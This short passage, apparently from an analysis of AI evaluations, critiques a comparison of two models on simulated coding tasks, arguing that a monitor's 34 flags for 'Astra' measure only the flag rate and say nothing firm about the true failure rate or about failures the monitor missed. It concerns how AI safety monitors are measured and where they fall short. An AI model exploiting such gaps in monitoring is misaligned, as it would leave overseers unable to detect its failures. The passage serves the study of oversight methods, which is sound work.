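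OpenAI's comparison of the same two models on simulated coding tasks has a different weakness, because an interval calculated from its counts covers only the monitor's flag rate, not the failure rate. A false-positive rate of 0.06% would account for all 34 of Astra's flags. To estimate the failure rate, the reader also needs to know how many flags people confirmed and how many failures the monitor probably missed.
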